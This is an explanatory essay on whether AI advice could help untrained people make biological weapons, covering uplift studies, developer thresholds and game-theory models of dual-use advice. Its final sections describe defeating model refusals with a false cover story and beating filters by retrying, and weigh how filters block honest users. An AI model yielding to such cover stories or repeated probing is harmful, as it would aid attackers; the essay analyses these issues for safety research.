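Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the people able to kill on a large scale have rarely wanted to, and that AI could give that ability to people who do. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the training and discipline. Amodei fears that an AI could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps people who know little about computers to fix them.

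Some invented figures show why this could matter so much. Suppose 100,000 specialists could carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any given year. On average, there would be one attack every 10,000 years. If AI gave the same ability to 100 million people, each ten times as likely to attack, there would be an average of one attack a year, even though nearly all of those people would be harmless.

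Sceptics reply that hardly anyone wants mass death. Transformer quotes David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, as saying that most people don't want to do terrorism and are busy. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science a year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This record is good evidence that experts rarely become mass murderers, but that also follows from Amodei's argument. It is much weaker evidence of what untrained people would do with the same ability, because they have never had it.

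Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people AI would help most may not want a bioweapon, because it might infect them, wouldn't let them choose their victims, and would take months of patient work. In the invented example, if 99 out of 100 would-be attackers gave up for such reasons, the world could expect one attack a century instead of one a year, which is still a hundred times the original risk. Amodei thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible. But he doesn't want to rely on that, because a disturbed person's motives can change and ideological terrorists are often patient.

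Some groups have had both the motive to end the world and a good deal of ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable scientific expertise. Nielsen recounts that its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Their nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. The cult's money and educated members were not enough to end the world, but Nielsen fears that AI would supply the missing competence.

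### Whether defenders could keep up

The same knowledge could help people defend themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a sudden burst of new technology would raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but recommends using the burst to develop protective technologies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that faster progress can itself make the world safer. The argument assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote. Suppose a danger would arrive in ten years and its antidote in twenty. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in five and ten years, and the world would be exposed for five years instead of ten.

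Halving the delay would do little good if an attacker could follow the recipe in a month. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) points out that defenders must also deploy the antidote fully and decide to use it in time, besides inventing it.

Defenders have better prospects in some fields than in others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers can fix the ones they know about. Biology is less favourable to defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that germs multiply by themselves, while cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently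 have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase it. One study is not conclusive, but Amodei also expects defenders to lag, because they would have to organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people while the disease was spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that speeding up defence may be a hopeless strategy if some future weapons are much easier to make than to stop.

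The work needed to defend against these attacks depends on how many of them each defence can stop. The 2017 paper describes a scenario with a million possible attacks, each needing its own defence that takes a year to develop, which would leave the world exposed for a million years. This assumes that defenders deal with one threat at a time and that no defence works against two of them. But cleaner indoor air could protect people from many airborne diseases at once, including some that nobody has seen before. Nielsen repeats a half-serious observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much per square foot as San Francisco property, so protecting ordinary buildings might be affordable if the threat became bad enough.

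Bostrom doubts that people can rely on such defences arriving in time. He thinks a general solution would need much stronger global governance, and surveillance close enough for the police to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that states have carried out many of the deadliest massacres in history, so a global surveillance state could itself cause the kind of catastrophe Bostrom wants to prevent.

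### Why nobody can safely prove the danger

The most direct way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists would be to publish one, but then everyone who checked the proof would have the recipe. Even a hint can be dangerous. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that after McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is still hard to get.

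Bostrom finds the same difficulty in an imagined world where bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make them and wants his colleagues to stop publishing related research. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them would spread the secret.

A lack of detail is weak evidence for or against these warnings, because a responsible person who knew the details would keep quiet and a person who knew nothing would have none to give. Nielsen recalls an AI investor who complained that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong, which would be a fair objection to most other warnings. In the talk that became *Which Future?*, Nielsen discussed particular viruses, but he left that part out of the published version even though all of it was public knowledge. He expected critics to call the talk vague without the details and irresponsible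 with them.

Secrecy also makes bad arguments harder to expose, because someone with no evidence can claim to have evidence that is too dangerous to share. Sceptics would struggle to refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because they would have to rule out every technology that anyone might ever invent. Even a recipe written by a human would not show that AI makes the danger worse, because the human had managed without it. Nielsen thinks these difficulties explain why people so often fall back on intuition or their friends' beliefs. He has met quite a few imaginative scientists who find recipes for ruin plausible, but their intuitions are far from proof.

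Scientists can sometimes discuss a danger openly before anyone can create it. In 2024 a group of them warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape immune defences and spread unchecked. Some of the scientists had been working on the basic elements of mirror life and publicly gave up that work. Amodei notes that their report put the creation of mirror bacteria one to a few decades away, so they could explain what the bacteria might do without having a finished recipe to reveal. Researchers can also test part of the argument by measuring how much AI helps untrained people with harmless laboratory work.

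## How much AI advice has helped people do biology

Whether an AI could guide an untrained person through laboratory work depends as much on the work as on the AI. Sceptics argue that weapons programmes failed because they lacked practical skill, suitable materials and good organisation, and that text provides none of these. Researchers have started to test part of that argument by giving some beginners access to AI and others no access.

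### Why sceptics doubt that instructions are enough

A Soviet institute that had designed a biological weapon sent samples and extensive written protocols to the plant that was to produce it, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant still needed five years to produce the weapon, and the final version differed from the original. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the instructions to the site then took another three years of testing.

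Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, tells this story in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that written protocols leave out tacit knowledge. A scientist may be unaware of the habit that makes an experiment work, so a newcomer can pick it up only by working alongside the scientist for a long time. Other knowledge belongs to a team, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up because no member has all of it. A secret group has difficulty building up either kind, because it usually starts with little expertise and its precautions against discovery get in the way of learning.

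Growing a germ is also only the first stage of making a weapon. The later stages need different skills, and a failure in any of them can ruin the earlier work. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes ran into contamination that they could not overcome. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards AI as the latest in a line of technologies since the 1980s that were each expected to let amateurs make such weapons. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she attributes this expectation to the habit of analysing biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. Biological equipment is sold openly because it has peaceful uses, so people conclude that the weapons must be easy to make, but her oral history of the two programmes persuaded her that they are not.

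Olvera illustrates the sceptics' case with a calculation in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the plan will succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. AI may make some steps easier, but she expects the overall odds to stay extremely low because so many other steps remain hard.

AI could still greatly increase a plan's chance of success, even if that chance remained low. If it raised the odds from 50 to 90 per cent on three of the seven steps, the plan would succeed 4.6 per cent of the time, nearly six times as often as before. This calculation allows only one attempt at each step. Somebody who had a 50 per cent chance on each attempt, could try every step up to four times, and could tell each time whether it had worked would have about a 64 per cent chance of completing all seven. A real attacker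 would run short of money, materials or nerve, and might not be able to tell whether a step had worked. Still, the example shows how much success depends on recognising a failure and knowing what to change.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has published a reply to the sceptics, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their four co-authors have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They point out that "tacit knowledge" can refer to any know-how an experiment needs, from the basic to the very rare. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a security strategy that relies on attackers being inexperienced is weak.

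The two sides are partly describing different projects. Stepnogorsk had to produce a particular weapon for a state, whereas a lone attacker could choose whichever was easiest to make. That makes the Soviet example less reassuring, but it doesn't show that even the easiest weapon is easy to make. SecureBio could prove that only by describing the simplest path, which it shouldn't do, so outsiders have to rely a good deal on its scientists' judgment.

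### Beginners with AI against experts without it

Much of the alarm about AI and biology comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work and troubleshooting. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on parts of the test, while biology novices with AI scored 28 per cent. AI models working alone did much better than both groups, and the latest as of May 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists.

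The experts' score is better than it looks, because each question has four to ten statements and the person answering must pick out every true one. Someone with a 75 per cent chance of judging each statement correctly would get a five-statement question right only 24 per cent of the time. Guessing on five statements would succeed 3 per cent of the time, not far below the 5 per cent that novices managed with the internet alone. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues as they would at work.

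More importantly, whoever wrote the question had already noticed that something was wrong and decided which facts were relevant. A beginner in a laboratory has to do both before asking an AI anything. The 55 to 61 per cent therefore measures how well the models handle well-posed problems, which a beginner may never manage to pose.

The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices who had several AI models with novices who had only the internet. "In silico" means on a computer, so nobody handled anything living. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, with AI for one task and without it for the next. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds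 and could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, either with AI or without.

AI raised the novices' accuracy roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. That is a large uplift, though they still got more than four answers in five wrong. The paper's headline figure is that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and they were about 1 to 19 without AI and about 1 to 5 with it.

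Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a test about human pathogens, for example, they scored 41 per cent against the experts' 31. The experts did better in molecular biology, with 33 per cent against 25. AI made no significant difference on one long virology problem, where the novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it 58. The researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, AI helped on other problems partly by finding the right source. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

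On many of the tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the AI's answer. In molecular biology the best model scored 49 per cent alone, nearly twice what the novices scored with its help. Most of the novices (83 per cent) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But checking helps only if the checker can tell which answer is wrong, and the novices who deferred more to AI tended to score higher.

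The novices also could not tell when they were right. Those with AI who said they were 100 per cent confident were correct about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those without it. Access to AI therefore made them better calibrated as well as more confident, but someone with a legitimate question who acted on that certainty would still have been wrong more often than right.

The study is small for the conclusions drawn from it. The written questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test, relied on ten people, and some participants had tested language models before. A few found questions from two of the public tests online. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. These limitations are unlikely to account for the rise from 5 to 17 per cent, but they make it uncertain how large the effect would be for other people.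 Zhang and colleagues say that whether the effect carries over to physical laboratories is an urgent open question.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Few researchers had tried to measure how much AI advice helps people do biology before 2025. Earlier hands-on studies, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. A pilot that size can help researchers design a better study, but one gifted or clumsy participant can change its result.

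*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

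Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers taught them safety rules and gave them four hours of training in using AI, but did not teach them laboratory methods. Participants had to work out for themselves what to do and which supplies to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who did not know which group each participant was in judged the results. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot copy itself.

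| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling very small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five without it. This surprised many experts. The median forecast had been that 27 per cent would complete them with AI and 12 per cent without.

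The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the group without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

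Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is given the results. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5 per cent. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned beforehand, but it uses much more of the laboratory data.

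The AI group also got further before failing. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. AI was most useful for growing cells, which people with AI managed about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI completed that task, against 63 per cent of those without. An attacker who gets further may eventually finish, given more than eight weeks, but may also complete many early stages and never learn to do the last one.

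The table also shows a problem with Olvera's arithmetic, which treats the steps as independent. If success at each core task were unrelated to success at the others, about 2 per cent of the AI group and 1 per cent of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were several times higher because the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Multiplying average success rates therefore understates what the most capable beginners can do, and those beginners matter most to an estimate of risk.

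Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the sceptics' view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

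Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that such trials may underestimate or overestimate the effect of AI outside them. Their results depend on how well people use a model as well as how good the model is. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, for instance, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. A real attacker might learn to use AI better or have more time, but would have to work without the trial's equipped laboratory, ready supplies and safety officers. The trial's tasks also stopped well short of making a weapon.

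### How far bad advice explains the result

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were just not good enough. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, which makes it possible to partly separate the two explanations.

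Rodriguez and colleagues examined the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right inputs from a list and a suitable method for combining them. They could make both choices at a computer, where a language model ought to be most useful. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. According to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

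But many of the 56 had requested several inputs, some right and some wrong, and then had to choose among them. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to see what each person did in their last attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 had used a wrong combination, and four more had the right inputs but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21 per cent, under the original count.

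The 41 per cent figure may be too high for beginners in general. People who found a workable plan were perhaps more careful or able than the rest, and those with a bad plan might have failed in the lab anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The figures also partly support the sceptics, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

But if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the people who had only the internet. On that generous assumption, better advice at one decision point would have produced a substantial uplift where there was none. It would not have had the same effect on the whole sequence, because most people would presumably still have failed to produce the virus.

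Some bad plans may not have been the model's fault, since a participant could ignore good advice or ask a question too vague for any adviser to answer well. Still, the mid-2025 models were often wrong, and the reanalysis found that they handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Beginners are the most likely to write poor prompts and to miss errors in the replies.

### What happens as the advice improves

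Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI does not remove the need for expertise. One of her reasons is that people who know too little about a field cannot evaluate an AI's guidance in it, so they will follow its critical errors. The reanalysis supports her on this point, at least for the models of 2025. But the protection comes from the errors, and it weakens as they become rarer, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will still do well by following all of it if all of it is good.

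This could happen quite suddenly. Suppose a project depends on twenty pieces of advice, any one of which would ruin it if wrong, and the beginner catches no mistakes. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, all twenty pieces will be right in about 12 per cent of projects. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, they will all be right in about 82 per cent. An expert who could catch nine out of ten mistakes would reach 82 per cent with the less accurate adviser. On these assumptions, a more accurate adviser brings the beginner closer to the expert, but only in the part of the work that consists of following advice.

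As an AI's advice becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes may become more dangerous for an honest beginner, who has little reason to question an adviser that has been right for months.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on better answers on a computer and has not yet been confirmed in a laboratory, where a person would have to carry out the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about tacit knowledge would also still apply, because a beginner would have to adapt even flawless instructions to local equipment and conditions.

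Adapting to what happens is still difficult for AI as well. In September 2026 the start-up Gamow Labs published *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. Five AI agents received the evidence that a laboratory had at a particular moment and had to choose the next step without seeing what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

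One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. This is encouraging for scientists, who may be able to supply such hints, and suggests that an expert could get much more from the same model than a beginner could. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, which each agent attempted once. Its standard is the laboratory's own decision, although scientists can reasonably disagree about what to try next.

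OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI argues that older tests miss these difficulties because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. A beginner who ran into trouble would want an adviser who could interpret messy data, so progress on this test would be more relevant to uplift than another high score on textbook questions. However, OpenAI wrote the test and graded its own models on it.

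Experts can recognise some of an adviser's errors and already have the practical skill that beginners lack, so AI might help them attempt something new, while beginners would still be struggling to repeat existing work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that experts can interpret AI's suggestions better, but says they would still have to test them in a laboratory. In his essay for METR, Righetti wants researchers to begin pilot studies of expert teams now. Experts are harder to recruit than students, though, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before. The research also needs closer oversight because it could produce something dangerous.

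### What developers conclude about their own models

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish an eight-week trial with it. So they set thresholds in advance and strengthen their safeguards when they can no longer show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI's "High" level in biology covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

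OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. This does not mean the companies found that the danger exists. Their concern is compatible with the result of the laboratory trial, which found no significant effect but did not rule one out.

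Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring a bioweapon, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025. They also complain that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The trials with beginners can neither confirm nor refute that judgment, because it is not about beginners.

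Reflection, another AI developer, reached a more reassuring conclusion about its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It asked a small number of novices to write a plan for a dangerous piece of laboratory work, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model with public weights. Assessors checked the plans for 14 features that a successful one should have. Nobody carried out any laboratory work. The company states that the results were not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier. It concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices.

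The evidence does not support that conclusion. The company's stated purpose was to learn whether releasing the second AI model adds to the danger that the first already poses, and comparing the two can help to show that. The comparison cannot show how much either model helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone, because both groups had AI. With so few participants, finding no difference between the models is not good evidence that there is none. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials could answer the question much better if they are large enough and include people who have only the internet.

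In each of these cases the developer set the threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it. Outsiders have done some of the most informative work, but they are not entirely separate from the industry or from one another. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, supplied several of Zhang's co-authors, published the main reply to the sceptics and took part in the reanalysis. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, thanks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, for its support. These ties are no reason to dismiss the findings, and Active Site reported a result that made AI look less dangerous than experts had expected. Still, a repeat of the work by a group that had no part in it would be useful.

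Another difficulty is that such trials are slow. A team of four needed more than a year to prepare and run the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were still working. In his METR essay, Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, to check whether developers' quicker pre-release tests are still a good guide. The first trial makes later ones easier to interpret, because researchers now know roughly how well beginners do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, researchers would know that something important had changed.

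Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could take on some of this work. Hindustan Times reports that its purposes include speeding up medical research and preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, so as much as two-thirds of the money may come from companies whose models the lab would need to examine. The government's share alone would pay for dozens of trials like the one in 2025, which cost $1.9 million.

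## Whether an adviser can help honest users without helping attackers

As AI advice improves, developers would like it to help only honest users. Mattsson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a message from a worried employee asking what tactics a coworker might use against them. They said that the sender might be lying and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. Claude replied that no answer could do that, but that it could get close by writing for the person being targeted and leaving out what a bully would want. It suggested steps such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague.

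Such advice seems more useful for defence than for attack. But the full list of tactics might have prepared a sincere person better, and a bully might still learn something from the safer answer. Mattsson and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether a cleverer adviser could avoid this trade-off.

### A defender, an attacker and public advice

The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses. Both players know what every combination of moves is worth, but they may not be able to work out how best to play. The AI can work it out and gives advice. It doesn't know who is asking, so the attacker can read anything the defender can.

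Suppose the defender has one guard and two warehouses. She loses 3 if the attacker robs the large warehouse when it is unguarded, 1 if he robs the small one when it is unguarded, and nothing if he meets the guard. If she always guards the large warehouse, he can rob the small one every time and she loses 1. She does better by choosing at random, with a three-quarters chance of guarding the large one. Her average loss is then 3/4 whichever warehouse he attacks (a quarter of 3 at the large one, or three-quarters of 1 at the small one).

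No other plan guarantees her a smaller average loss. This plan is her *maximin* strategy, the one that makes her worst possible average result as good as it can be. The attacker's equivalent, the *minimax* strategy, makes her best possible average result as bad as it can be. Here he should rob the large warehouse a quarter of the time, because she then loses an average of 3/4 wherever she puts the guard.

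In symbols, A is the table of the defender's payoffs, p is the list of probabilities with which she chooses her options, and q is the attacker's list. Her average payoff is pᵀAq, which means multiplying each payoff by the chance that it occurs and adding up the results. The value of the game is

v(A) = max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq)

The two sides are always equal, and in the example both are −3/4. The maximin strategy, p\*, achieves the first maximum, and the minimax strategy, q\*, achieves the second minimum.

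### Why advice that fully helps the defender also helps the attacker

Let s(A) be the AI's advice about game A. Mattsson and colleagues prove that the advice cannot meet all of these conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: for every game A, the defender can use s(A) to compute p\*.
- Less than maximal harm: for at least one game A, the attacker cannot compute q\* even with s(A).
- Ignorance of who is asking: s(A) is the same for both players, and both have everything they need to interpret it.

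The attacker is assumed to be able to solve any problem the defender can, and also to solve systems of linear equations. Finding the best strategy from scratch is at least as hard as solving such equations, and computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that it is harder.

The proof starts with an adviser that always gives the defender enough information to compute p\*. The attacker reads the same advice and is at least as capable, so he can compute p\* too. From p\* he can see which options she uses and work out which of his attacks do best against them. He then needs a mixture of those attacks that makes her options equally good for her. In the warehouse game, let q be the chance that he robs the large warehouse. She loses 1 − q on average if she guards the large one, and 3q if she guards the small one. These are equal when q is 1/4, which is his best strategy.

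A game with thousands of options has thousands of equations, but they are of the same kind. The hard part was finding out which options belonged in the equations, and the attacker can learn that from the defender's plan. The theorem covers "generic" games, where the equations have exactly one solution. Almost all games are generic, since a tiny random change to the payoffs removes the exceptions. The attacker can therefore compute q\* in every game the theorem covers, which violates the condition that harm be less than maximal.

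An ordinary computer can solve quite large zero-sum games, so an attacker often wouldn't need the AI's help. Mattsson and colleagues also prove the result for a family of games that may be much harder to solve. The defender has many guards of different strengths and divides them between two targets. The attacker should strike the first target two-thirds of the time if the guards can be split into two equally strong groups, and half the time if they can't. Nobody knows a quick general method for telling whether an equal split exists. But the defender's best plan uses one whenever it does, so an attacker who reads the plan can tell at once how often to strike the first target.

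Maximal harm means only that the attacker knows his best strategy, not that he wins. In the warehouse game, a defender who follows her own best strategy still loses at most 3/4 on average, whatever the attacker has read. The danger is greater for people who never took the advice. Someone who always guarded the large warehouse would lose nothing to a naive robber who always went there, but would lose 3/4 on average to one who had read the AI's plan. In an epidemic, much of the public would not have taken the advice either.

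Any two of the conditions can hold together, provided the attacker cannot find his best strategy unaided. The AI can tell only the defender, tell everyone, or say nothing. The theorem also allows for an adviser that gives the defender a good deal of help, but less than the maximum. It does not show how much more protection she would have if the adviser helped her less by a given amount.

### When telling part of the truth works better

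A second model makes this easier to calculate. In it, the players can work out their best moves but don't know a fact about the world that the AI knows.

In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one place. If only one player finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI privately tells the defender where to look, she always finds the treasure. She gets 1 when the attacker guesses wrong and 1/2 when he guesses right, each of which happens half the time, so her average rises to 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they always share the treasure, and she gets 1/2, the same as her average without advice.

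The adviser can do better when some facts are useful only to the defender. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states of the world. In states A and B, only the defender's choice matters, and she wins if she knows the state. In C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and he wins if he knows the state. With no information, each player's expected payoff is 1/2 in every state. The table gives the defender's average payoff under different policies for what the AI makes public.

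| State | AI reveals nothing | AI reveals every state | AI reveals only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the AI stays silent in both C and D, the attacker learns that the state is one of the two but not which. The defender therefore gets 3/4, the same as with private advice in the treasure game, even though the attacker hears everything the AI says.

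This is roughly what Claude tried to do when it left out what a bully would want. The policy is good when an adviser can separate the two kinds of fact, but much of biology is dual use, which makes it more like the treasure game. The sorting can be hard even in theory. Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public disclosure policy is computationally intractable in general, even for a restricted class of security games.

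### What the zero-sum assumption leaves out

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because they could define help and harm precisely in them, and they do not claim that most real dealings are zero-sum. An honest user often has no opponent. The research group wants to cure a disease, and many of the facts it needs would be useless to an attacker. The theorem shows that a conflict between help and harm can be unavoidable, but not how often biologists face one. Attackers and defenders may also want different kinds of information. An attacker might settle for an incomplete answer that he could use quickly, while a defender might want protection against many kinds of attack.

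When the players' interests are only partly opposed, a well-meaning adviser can make the defender worse off. In one of the paper's games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. He launches a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. Now suppose there is also an AI that knows how strong she is, can prove it publicly, and always acts in her interest. If she is strong, the AI announces it, the attacker leaves her alone, and her payoff is 3. If she is weak, the AI says nothing, but the attacker infers her weakness from its silence and launches a major attack, which leaves her with a payoff of −10. Her average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5.

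The AI could prevent this by committing never to comment on her strength, even when a comment would help. Refusals can also give away information. If an adviser refused to discuss a method only when it would work, a refusal would confirm that the method worked. Refusing to discuss the subject at all would reveal less but turn away more of the honest users.

### Giving up some helpfulness

Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers can add filters. These are separate programs that read the question, the draft answer or both, and block anything that looks hazardous. An attacker who persuades the model that a request is innocent still has to get past the filter. The Frontier Model Forum describes this layering as general practice among developers, but says many of the available safeguards need more research.

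The coworker example shows how a false story can defeat a refusal. Mattsson and colleagues also cite Wolf and colleagues' finding that making bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it does not protect a model against deliberately crafted prompts. One reason is that attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses a dangerous request one time in twenty, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through. A developer who closes the account after three blocked requests cuts that chance to about 14 per cent, at least until the attacker opens another account. A filter is therefore much more useful when somebody tracks who triggers it.

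Filters can also block far more honest questions than malicious ones, because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten in every million biology questions come from attackers, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of those but also 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will block nine or ten malicious questions and about 10,000 honest ones. The developer can block fewer honest questions by filtering only the most dangerous subjects, but those still blocked will then come mostly from people who study dangerous diseases, including those who develop vaccines.

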